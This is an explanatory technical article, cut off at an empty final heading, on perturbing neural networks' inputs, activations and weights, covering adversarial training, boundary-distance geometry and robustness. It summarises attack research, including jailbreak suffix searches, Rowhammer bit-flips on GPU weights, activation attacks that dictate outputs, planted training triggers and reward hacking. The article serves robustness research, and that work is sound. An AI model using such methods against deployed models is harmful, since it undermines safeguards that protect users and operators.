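# Input, parameter and activation spaces in neural networks, and why the choice matters for robustness

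## The three places where a neural network can be perturbed

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until the outputs are correct for a large set of examples. A network is robust to a change if its output stays correct despite the change. The study of robustness grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate classifier mislabel it. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example.

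A perturbation is a change to a neural network's inputs, activations or parameters. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output, and whoever runs the program can overwrite them. Parameters can change because someone edits them, a memory chip fails, or an engineer compresses the model to save space. Most methods for making networks robust involve finding the most harmful changes in one of these three places and training the network to withstand them.

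### Notation and a small example

A neural network can be written as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ contains all the parameters. It computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer of a classifier gives one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the classifier's prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

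A network can be split at some layer, so that $f(x;\theta)=g(h(x))$, where $h$ turns the input into an activation and $g$ turns the activation into logits. The input $x$, the activation $h(x)$ and the parameters $\theta$ are each a list of numbers, so they are points in input space, activation space (also called latent space) and parameter space respectively. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in an input space with 3,072 dimensions, and one trained version of a 70-billion-parameter language model is a point in a parameter space with 70 billion dimensions.

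The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. When the margin is zero, the input lies on the decision boundary, the set of points at which the highest-scoring class changes. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is given the correct answer $y$, and its gradient gives the direction that raises the loss fastest. A norm measures the size of a change. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, so an $\ell_\infty$ bound of $\epsilon$ on an image means that no pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$.

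A toy classifier shows how the spaces differ. It has two inputs and two hidden units, $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. The logit for class A is $h_1$ plus a bias, and the logit for class B is $h_2$ plus a bias. Both biases start at zero, so the margin in favour of A is $x_1-x_2$ and the boundary is the line $x_1=x_2$. The input $(2,1)$ gives the activation $(1,0)$ and a margin of 1.

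Moving the input to $(1.5,1.5)$ brings it to the boundary. Raising $h_2$ from 0 to 1 while keeping the input fixed also brings the margin to zero, but no input can produce the resulting activation, $(1,1)$, because the two hidden units are never positive together. Lowering A's bias from 0 to −1 also brings the margin to zero, but it does so by moving the boundary to $x_1=x_2+1$. As a result, an unchanged input at $(1.5,1)$ switches to class B.

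### How the spaces differ in structure

The same contrast appears in any linear layer. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that computes $Wx$. Perturbing the input by $\delta$ changes the output to $Wx+W\delta$, and perturbing the weights by $\Delta$ changes it to $Wx+\Delta x$. We can add a third case, perturbing the activation by $d$, which gives $Wx+d$. Here $d$ can be any vector, while $W\delta$ must lie in the column space of $W$. The effect of the weight change, $\Delta x$, depends on the input, so a $\Delta$ chosen to disrupt one example affects other examples differently.

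Perturbing the activations can reproduce the effect of any input perturbation, and can usually produce many other effects. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) shows formally that shifting the input by $\varepsilon$ amounts to adding $h(x+\varepsilon)-h(x)$ to the activation, so input perturbation is a constrained special case of activation perturbation.

Whether a space is continuous mainly affects how much computation it takes to search. Pixel values vary almost continuously, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that gradient methods therefore apply directly to images. A text prompt, however, is a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. An attacker who may append $m$ tokens to a prompt has $|V|^m$ possible suffixes, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025)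 point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that at 20 tokens, the possible suffixes far outnumber the particles in the known universe. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard algorithm for finding such suffixes, uses hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single attack.

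Tokens are discrete, but a language model's first layer replaces each one with a vector, its embedding, which can vary smoothly. Xhonneux and colleagues allow every token's embedding to move within a small ball, and their training runs need 299 times less computation than an earlier method that searched over tokens. However, *MixAT* (2025) notes that a perturbed embedding does not generally correspond to any token. Embedding perturbations belong to activation space because an embedding is the output of the model's first layer, although some papers call them input perturbations. Later research on language models also perturbs intermediate layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) traces this progression and explains that the move from tokens to embeddings was made to reduce computation.

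Activations are continuous at every depth, and each is specific to one input and one layer (and, in a language model, one token position). Parameters are also continuous, up to the precision of the hardware, but all inputs share them. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) calls the worst input perturbation a "local" worst case, found separately for each example, and the worst weight perturbation a "global" one that raises the loss over many examples together.

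Parameter space is also harder to reason about exactly. Formal verification tries to prove that no perturbation within a bound can cause an error, and according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), every notion of robustness in that literature concerns perturbations of the input. With fixed weights, a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of its input. When the weights can vary, weights from different layers multiply one another and the constraints become polynomial. The paper shows that checking safety when each weight can vary within a given interval is as hard as deciding whether a general statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers.

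### Who can act in each space

A threat model states what an attacker can change and by how much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, say it should also state the attacker's goals and knowledge, and argue that a claimed defence can't be tested without a threat model. What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, but in most image research the attacker uses the weights only to compute gradients and changes only the pixels. Carlini and colleagues consider flipping bits in the weights to be outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples.

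An ordinary user of a hosted model controls only the input. Someone who holds the weights, because the developer published them or a thief leaked them, controls all three spaces. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change the parameters, without seeing them, by supplying training examples. Che and colleagues call changes to activations and weights "tampering" and treat them as a realistic threat for open, leaked and fine-tunable models. NIST's list of six attacker capabilities for predictive AI includes control of the test data and control of the model, but has no separate entry for activations. That seems to match practice, because a person who can rewrite activations while a model runs usually has the weights already.

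Parameters can also change without an attack. Pruning sets some weights to zero and quantization rounds them to fewer bits, both to reduce the memory and computation a model needs. Hardware faults can change weights too. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) studies random faults, including weights stuck permanently at zero or one, and distinguishes them from deliberate bit-flips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) deliberately flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, a technique known as Rowhammer. Flipping one bit in the exponent of one stored weight caused accuracy drops of 56% to 80% across five image classifiers. The attacker needed a program running on the same card and error correction switched off. Input perturbations have a narrower effect, because altering an image harms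 only the model's answer to that image.

A method can perturb one space during training to protect against failures that arise in another. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb activations to protect against inputs that nobody thought to test, such as new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and hidden triggers planted in the training data. They state explicitly that they are not concerned with attackers who have access to activations.

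### One template, three positions for the perturbation

Most training methods in this field follow a template that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out for inputs:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds, for each example, the perturbation within the bound $\epsilon$ that makes the loss $L$ largest. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to make this worst loss small on average over the examples. The template is appealing because, if the worst loss is small, no permitted perturbation produces a wrong output.

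Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an $\ell_\infty$ bound, one step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any coordinate outside the permitted region to its edge. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* uses ten steps of 2/255 under a bound of 8/255, on a scale where 1 is full brightness. Without the projection, those steps could change a pixel by 20/255. A single step of the full size $\epsilon$ gives the fast gradient sign method, which is older and weaker.

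Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst a gradient-based attacker can do to an image. There is no comparable evidence for text. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated attacks on language models did worse than human jailbreakers and often failed even against undefended models, so a search over tokens may only reach a loss well below the true maximum.

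To train in activation space, as Casper and colleagues do, one moves the perturbation past the cut and leaves the rest alone. The inner problem becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

and PGD solves it as before, with gradients taken at the activation. This is latent adversarial training. The parameter-space version comes from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, who wanted better accuracy on ordinary test data and did not have attackers in mind:

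$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x;\theta+\Delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here the maximum is outside the average instead of inside it, because all the examples in a batch share one $\Delta$. A shared perturbation can never do more average damage than perturbations of the same size chosen separately for each example. When Zhang and colleagues compare this method with adversarial training, they write the maximum inside the average, which makes the two formulas look more alike than the algorithms are. Each example could in principle have its own weight perturbation, but hardly anyone does this at scale because, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) explains, each example needs its own copy of the model.

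A method can also perturb more than one of these places. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* perturbs inputs and weights in the same training step. Work on language models often changes the goal of the inner search as well. For example, Xhonneux and colleagues search for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply most likely, whereas the original template would raise the loss on the right answer.

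### Correcting activations while the model runs

All of these methods use perturbations only to find better parameters, so the finished network runs without perturbations. Other techniques leave the parameters unchanged and modify the activations every time the model runs. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of three open language models that tracks how closely a model is behaving like its usual helpful assistant. Clamping activations along this direction whenever they left their normal range reduced the rate of harmful or bizarre replies without lowering capabilities.

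*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 and $p=v^\top h$ the extent of the activation along it. Plain activation addition replaces $h$ with $h+sv$, the same shift for every token. Capping replaces it with

$$h-\max(0,\,p-\tau)\,v$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 2, an activation with $p=5$ is reduced by three units along $v$, and one with $p=1$ is unchanged. The method uses no inner maximisation and makes no gradient updates to the weights. It works only while the operator keeps the extra step in the program, so it offers little protection against someone who has downloaded the model and can remove that step.

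### Where the advocates of each space disagree

Perturbation sizes are hard to compare across the three places. A bound of 8/255 on pixels has a plain meaning but no obvious counterpart for activations or weights. Ren and colleagues faced this problem when they added random noise in each place to the same image classifiers, and they plotted the weight noise at a tenth of the scale of the other two. Their experiment also suggests that the places are not interchangeable. They deleted one class from a training set of small images and gave its label to half the images of another class, so nothing in the images distinguished the two labels. As activation noise grew, predictions moved steadily towards the reassigned label, while input noise and weight noise produced no consistent shift. These results are for random noise, which is a much gentler test than a worst-case search.

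No input can produce some activations. Casper and colleagues count such activations as an advantage, since a search that includes them may expose failures that a search over inputs would miss. A sceptic can reply that this directs effort at states the network will never be in.

Advocates of parameter space have to show that robustness to parameter perturbations carries over to input perturbations. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) starts from the idea that every input perturbation has a matching parameter perturbation, with $f(x+\delta;\theta)=f(x;\theta+\Delta)$. For a single nonzero input $x$ to a linear layer with weights $W$, any $\Delta$ that satisfies $\Delta x=W\delta$ works. It is much less clear whether training against one $\Delta$ shared by a whole batch protects a network from a $\delta$ tailored to each example. Whichever space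 one prefers on principle, experiments are still needed to determine which kind of training makes a network hardest to fool with the inputs people actually send, given the same compute and the same accuracy on ordinary data.

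## How far away the decision boundary is in each space

In each of the three spaces, robustness is the size of the smallest perturbation that reduces the logit margin to zero. Computing this size exactly is intractable for a large network, so researchers usually estimate it from the margin and its gradient, which are easy to compute.

### The margin-over-gradient rule

Write $\gamma$ for the margin and $z$ for the quantity that changes, which can be the input $x$, the activation $h$ or the parameters $\theta$. A small change $\delta$ to $z$ gives

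$$\gamma(z+\delta)\approx\gamma(z)+\nabla_z\gamma\cdot\delta$$

To reach the boundary, the last term has to equal $-\gamma(z)$. A step of Euclidean length $\|\delta\|$ can lower the margin by at most $\|\nabla_z\gamma\|\,\|\delta\|$, and it does so only if it points directly against the gradient. The shortest step to the boundary therefore has a length of about

$$d_z\approx\frac{\gamma}{\|\nabla_z\gamma\|_2}$$

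*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives this rule for any pair of classes and for other norms. If the perturbation has an $\ell_\infty$ bound, for example, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The rule is exact for a classifier that only multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a bias. *DeepFool* (2015) shows that such a classifier's boundary around an input consists of flat pieces, one for each rival class, and that the smallest successful perturbation goes straight to the nearest piece. The nearest rival may not be the class with the second-highest logit. A rival whose logit trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 1 is 2 units away, while one that trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 3 is 1 unit away.

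The chain rule links the input gradient to the activation gradient. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to $x$, then

$$\nabla_x\gamma=J^\top\nabla_h\gamma$$

Suppose $J$ stretches no vector by more than a factor $\sigma$. An input step of length $r$ then moves the activation by at most about $\sigma r$. The activation must move at least $d_h$ to reach the boundary, so the input must move at least about $d_h/\sigma$.

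At the last hidden layer the logits are linear in the activation, so the distance to the decision boundary is easy to compute. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) points out that if the last layer's weight vectors are all equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to this distance. Ranking images by margin then also ranks them by distance. This ranking holds in input space only if the earlier layers preserve it, a property the paper calls margin consistency. Without this property, two images can have the same margin while one of them is much easier to attack.

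Elsayed and colleagues also used the rule for training, by penalising examples whose estimated distance fell short of a target. They gave random labels to 80% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network with the penalty on its hidden and output layers reached 96.4% accuracy on test images, while one trained the ordinary way reached 93.9%. In all their tests, networks with the penalty only at the input did worse than those with it at the later layers.

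### A worked network

A small ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden units and no biases illustrates these distances. The hidden units have weight rows $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. The output weights are $(1,-1,1)$, and the output is the margin. For the input $x=(3,1)$, the hidden units receive 4, 2 and 3, all positive, so $h=(4,2,3)$ and the margin is $4-2+3=5$.

| What changes | Gradient of the margin | Gradient norm | Distance to the boundary |
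|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $(1,2)$ | $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ | 2.24 |
| Activation | $(1,-1,1)$ | $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ | 2.89 |
| First-layer weights | each output weight times $x$ | $\sqrt{30}\approx5.48$ | 0.91 |
| Output weights | $(4,2,3)$ | $\sqrt{29}\approx5.39$ | 0.93 |

The shortest input perturbation is $(-1,-2)$, which moves the input to $(2,-1)$. The hidden units then receive 1, 3 and 2, and the margin is $1-3+2=0$. All four distances are exact in this example, because no hidden unit switches off along the way and no other piece of the boundary lies closer.

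The shortest activation perturbation moves $h$ to about $(2.33,3.67,1.33)$, which no input can produce. The input perturbation moves the activation by $(-3,1,-1)$, which has length 3.32, compared with 2.89 for the shortest activation perturbation. Here $J$ stretches vectors by at most $\sqrt3$, so the chain-rule bound gives an input distance of at least $2.89/1.73=1.67$. The true distance is larger, at 2.24, because inputs cannot move the activation straight toward the boundary.

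The first-layer weight distance is the activation distance divided by the length of the input, or $2.89/\sqrt{10}=0.91$. The weight and input distances have different units, and scaling one layer up and the other down to compensate changes the weight distance without changing any prediction, so comparing the two distances doesn't show that this network is more fragile in its weights than in its inputs.

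### When the approximation fails

For the same network, the rule gives a wrong estimate at the input $(1,3)$. The second hidden unit is off there, the margin is again 5, and the gradient is $(2,1)$, so the rule again predicts a distance of 2.24. Moving that distance against the gradient leads to $(-1,2)$, where the margin is still 1 because the third hidden unit switched off along the way and the margin then fell more slowly. The nearest point with zero margin is $(-1,1)$, which is 2.83 away.

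The error can also go the other way. If the margin falls as $1-t-t^2/2$ along some direction, the rule predicts a distance of 1, but the boundary is at 0.73. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, therefore add the next term of the expansion:

$$\gamma(x+\delta)\approx\gamma(x)+\nabla_x\gamma\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the margin's surface bends. A small gradient protects an input only if the bending is also small. *Neural Expansion* (2026) instead keeps the whole error of the linear approximation. Its lower bound on the distance in a chosen direction is the margin minus the total error, divided by the combined slopes of the two competing logits. Once the error exceeds the margin, the bound gives no information. The proof also requires the two logits to have different slopes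 in that direction, because otherwise the linear rule predicts that the boundary is infinitely far away.

The linear rule is also inaccurate when several layers of weights change at once, because it ignores the product of their changes. In the worked network, the gradient over both layers has norm $\sqrt{59}$, which gives an estimated distance of 0.65. Taking that step still leaves a margin of 0.36. The true distance is a little more than 0.65, though well below the distance for either layer alone.

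We can also judge a weight change by how far it moves the boundary in input space. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) divides the boundary shift that quantization causes near an image by the image's first-order distance to the boundary. If this ratio is large, the boundary may cross the image. If quantization changes the gap between two logits by at most $\varepsilon$, and the gradient of that gap has norm at least $\mu$ near the boundary, the boundary moves by at most roughly $\varepsilon/\mu$. The boundary can therefore move furthest where the gradient is small, which is also where the first-order distances are longest.

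### A weight change is an activation shift, for one input

For a single input $a$ to a layer, changing the layer's weights by $\Delta W$ has the same effect as adding the vector $s=\Delta W\,a$ to the layer's pre-activation, the value that enters the nonlinearity.

Many weight changes produce the same shift. Each row of $\Delta W$ only has to have the right inner product with $a$, and the shortest row that does so is a multiple of $a$. The smallest weight change, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm), is therefore

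$$\Delta W=\frac{s\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},\qquad \|\Delta W\|_F=\frac{\|s\|}{\|a\|}$$

The smallest weight change that produces a given activation shift is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector, so it has rank one. In the worked network, the shift $(-1.67,1.67,-1.67)$ takes the activation to the boundary. The smallest weight change that produces this shift has rows $(-0.5,-0.17)$, $(0.5,0.17)$ and $(-0.5,-0.17)$, and its norm is 0.91, as in the table.

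Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that this smallest change is unique and use it to study in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The examples shift the vector that enters a layer, and a rank-one weight change can reproduce that shift without them. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the intermediate outputs with the examples matched those with altered weights and no examples to about one part in a million.

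However, the change depends on the input. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that each position in a sequence has its own rank-one update.

### Why the equivalence fails across many inputs

A single weight change $\Delta W$ that produces a chosen shift for each of several layer inputs must satisfy $\Delta W A=S$, where the columns of $A$ are the inputs and the columns of $S$ are the corresponding shifts. A solution exists only if, whenever a linear combination of the inputs is zero, the same combination of the shifts is also zero. For example, no weight change can give $(3,1)$ and $(6,2)$ the same nonzero shift, because doubling the input doubles the shift. The rank-one change above has no effect on $(1,-3)$, which is perpendicular to $(3,1)$.

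Wide layers make this condition easier to meet, since a layer with 4,096 inputs can match any set of shifts for up to 4,096 linearly independent input vectors. The required change can still be very large. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and need opposite shifts of length 2.89, $\Delta W$ must map their difference to a vector of length 5.78, so its norm must be at least 57.8. An exact match is usually impossible for a whole dataset.

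An approximate match may still be useful. Dherin and colleagues used least squares to fit one fixed weight change to up to 100 queries in a single-layer model trained on linear regression. As they used more queries, the outputs of the model with this weight change approached those of the model with the full prompt, including on held-out queries. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, go from weights to activations by averaging the shifts that one weight change causes over many examples. After a single training step on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, the average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.58 to a direction computed separately, using true and false statements (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). The average keeps what the shifts have in common but discards the variation between examples, which an attack tailored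 to each example would exploit.

This limit applies to a claim in Li (2026), *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*. Li trains image classifiers while adding a learned shift for each class to one hidden layer. The paper's first proposition equates an activation shift with a change to that layer's weights "for the given input". Li concludes that the method finds flat minima, meaning parameter settings around which the loss rises little in any direction.

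The conclusion doesn't follow, because flatness concerns one weight change applied to all the data, whereas matching Li's shifts generally takes a different weight change for each image. In a plain feedforward network, adding the same shift $\delta$ to a layer's output for every input is equivalent to adding $W'\delta$ to the next layer's bias, where $W'$ is the next layer's weight matrix. But Li gives different classes different shifts, so no single bias change reproduces them all.

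This explanation has two further gaps. First, the proposition requires the nonlinearity applied to $\Delta W\,a$ to equal the shift, but a ReLU can't produce a shift with negative components. Matching the shift before the nonlinearity, as in the worked network, fixes this if the resulting activations are not negative. Second, Li's method chooses shifts that lower the loss for some classes, so it doesn't train against the worst case for those classes. The classifier may still end up in a flat region, but checking this would require measuring the loss under shared weight perturbations. Li's method has an error rate of 21.92% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), 0.73 points below an earlier method that perturbs logits, which is evidence for the method but not for this explanation of it.

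### The smallest weight change that produces a chosen output

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, start from the outputs instead of the shifts. Let $g$ be the part of the network after the weight matrix, $Y$ the current logits and $\tilde Y$ the logits that someone wants. Running $g$ backwards gives the pre-activations that would produce $\tilde Y$. Subtracting the current ones gives the required shifts, and the smallest weight change is

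$$\Delta W^*=\big(g^{-1}(\tilde Y)-g^{-1}(Y)\big)A^{\dagger}$$

$A^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. For one input it is $a^\top/\|a\|^2$, so the formula reduces to the rank-one result. For several inputs, the formula gives the smallest exact solution if one exists and the least-squares fit otherwise. The rank of the change can't exceed the number of inputs whose outputs change, so changing the outputs for a few inputs requires only a low-rank edit.

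The formula assumes that $g$ has an inverse near the current activation and that this inverse is defined at the target. ReLU generally has no inverse, because it maps every negative number to zero, but the formula still applies if the current and target values entering each ReLU are all positive and the rest of $g$ is invertible. When several activations give the same output, any one of them yields a valid weight change, though perhaps not the smallest. In the worked network, raising the second hidden unit by 5 also brings the margin to zero, but the matching first-layer change has a norm of 1.58 instead of 0.91.

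Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. The network used the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a fraction and is therefore invertible. For one point, they chose target logits that just put a rival class ahead, and computed the smallest weight change in each layer that would produce those logits. They then trained each layer separately to switch the point to the rival class, while penalising the size of the weight change.

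The trained changes switched the prediction in every layer under a weak penalty and in none under the strongest. No successful change was smaller than the formula's value. The closest were in the last two layers, at 0.110 against a predicted 0.104 and 0.112 against 0.105. The evidence for the first three layers is much looser. In the first layer, a change of 0.043 failed and one of 0.566 succeeded, leaving a wide range around the predicted threshold of 0.421. The theorem also gives the minimum only for the chosen target logits. The trained changes could use any logits that favoured the rival, so they could have been smaller without contradicting the theorem.

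For networks that don't meet the assumption, Evans and Tanner prove a looser bound. Let $L_\theta$ be the largest rate at which the logits can change as the parameters move. A change of Euclidean length $\|\Delta\theta\|$ can alter the prediction only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,L_\theta\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2$$

The bound resembles the margin-over-gradient rule, but replaces the gradient at one point with a worst-case rate. It covers changes to any number of layers and does not use an inverse. The bound is guaranteed only if $L_\theta$ holds along the whole path, but for trained networks Evans and Tanner estimate $L_\theta$ from derivatives at a single point.

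They tried it on an image classifier that they had trained to misclassify marked images after pruning. For one such image, the bound ruled out a change of prediction when they removed 10% of the weights, but not when they removed 11%. The prediction changed at 17%, when the weights had moved about 29 times the bound's minimum distance for a change. Some of that gap is expected because pruning removes small weights and doesn't follow the margin's gradient.

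For Phi-2, a language model from Microsoft, Evans and Tanner replaced the inverse with a linear approximation. They found that later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones. Using the approximation, they estimated that low-rank compression could reduce weight matrices from rank 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing outputs on the examples tested, while the looser bound allowed a reduction only to about 2,100. They describe the linear version as a tool for finding sensitive layers, not as a certificate.

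### Random directions and chosen directions

All these distances are measured in the direction in which the boundary is closest. In a random direction, the boundary is usually much further away. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about $1/\sqrt d$ along the gradient. A random perturbation must therefore be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the worst-case one to lower the margin by the same amount.

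Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, and a change of 1 in any of them would change the margin by 0.05. An attacker who knows the gradient can change every pixel by 8/255 in its most harmful direction, which lowers the margin by 4.8 because all 3,072 small contributions add up. Choosing the directions at random typically changes the margin by about 0.09, because most of the contributions cancel.

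*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that the $\sqrt d$ factor also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary's curvature is small enough. If an attacker can search only a random subspace of $k$ dimensions, the factor is about $\sqrt{d/k}$. An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can therefore fool the classifier with a perturbation only about ten times the minimum length.

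In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared adversarial and random perturbations on real images. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, and found adversarial perturbations for 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. When the random perturbations were up to five times as long as the adversarial one, at least one of the 2,000 caused a misclassification on 2.6% of the images. At up to ten times the length, the figure was 41%. For a standard classifier on ImageNet, whose images have about 150,000 pixel values, it was only 2.5% at ten times the length.

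The CIFAR-10 failures are much more common than they would be with a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat and the adversarial perturbation were the shortest possible, at least one of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long would succeed on only about 3 images in 100,000. Either the boundaries bend towards the images at that scale or the attack missed some shorter perturbations. Flat geometry therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

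Sutton and colleagues prove that, for a point near a flat boundary, the chance that a random perturbation crosses the boundary falls exponentially with the dimension. Testing with random noise can therefore make a fragile network look safe. On CIFAR-10, training with random noise left the networks about as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations and made them considerably less accurate.

The same geometry applies to activations and weights, but the protection it gives depends on how the noise scales with dimension. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko show that if each coordinate receives noise of a fixed size, the movement along any given direction doesn't shrink as dimensions are added. The angle to that direction gets closer to 90 degrees, but the perturbation also gets longer, and the two effects cancel. High dimension therefore protects against noise of a fixed total length but not against noise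 of a fixed size per weight, which is closer to what rounding every weight produces. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the loss responded roughly linearly to noise of about 0.0001 per weight, or a total length of about 2.2. Above that scale, curvature dominated and random changes became destructive.

### An early scaling result for activation attacks

In language models, researchers can vary how many dimensions an attacker controls. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, perturbed activations just after the embedding layer of small models to make them continue a prompt with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. The number of tokens Fort could dictate grew in proportion to the number of token positions whose activations the attacker controlled. Replacing the tokens themselves was far less effective per position. Per bit of information the attacker controlled,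 however, the two attacks were about equally strong on the one model where Fort compared them.

Fort took this as support for the hypothesis that networks are vulnerable when the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. The constant of proportionality, adjusted for the size of the activations, varied about threefold between models, so the relationship is approximate. Fort also didn't limit the size of the perturbation, so the results show how much an attacker can dictate with a given number of coordinates, but not how far those coordinates have to move.

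## The case for perturbing inputs

Most people who might attack a neural network can change only its inputs. A chatbot user chooses the prompt, and someone who puts tape on a road sign changes the image a car's camera records, but neither can change the weights or activations directly. Advocates of input-space methods conclude that robustness claims should be about inputs, and that researchers should test and, if possible, prove those claims in input space. If a network answers correctly for every image within a bound, nobody needs to know which layer might have failed on those images.

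People can also check an input bound by looking at the images it permits. Mądry and colleagues used such a check to reject an earlier report of 70% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.7, on a scale where 1 is full brightness. An attacker who can change each pixel by a little over 0.5 can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. The earlier evaluation had used only a weak, one-step attack.

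### From one gradient step to many

That one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This is a single PGD step of the full size $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that the attack works because networks are close to linear around an input, so thousands of tiny changes add up. On handwritten digits, a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

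An obvious defence is to train on images perturbed by the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that at large bounds this gives no robustness to PGD, because the network overfits to the narrow set of perturbations that the attack produces. At small bounds the loss is nearly linear, so one step produces roughly the same perturbation as PGD and the training is more useful.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" uses a bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. For each training image, the attack starts from a random point within the bound and takes seven PGD steps of 2/255. Training then updates the weights on the perturbed image and its correct label, as it would for an ordinary example. This update does not account for how new weights would change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies the shortcut if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum.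 Neither condition holds for a ReLU network, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

The trained network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so a robustness figure means little unless the attack is strong. Network size also mattered, since small networks that could learn the ordinary task sometimes gave the same answer to every image when trained against PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that the decision boundary has to avoid the whole box of permitted images around each example, so it must be more complicated than a boundary that only separates the examples.

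### The best robust accuracy so far

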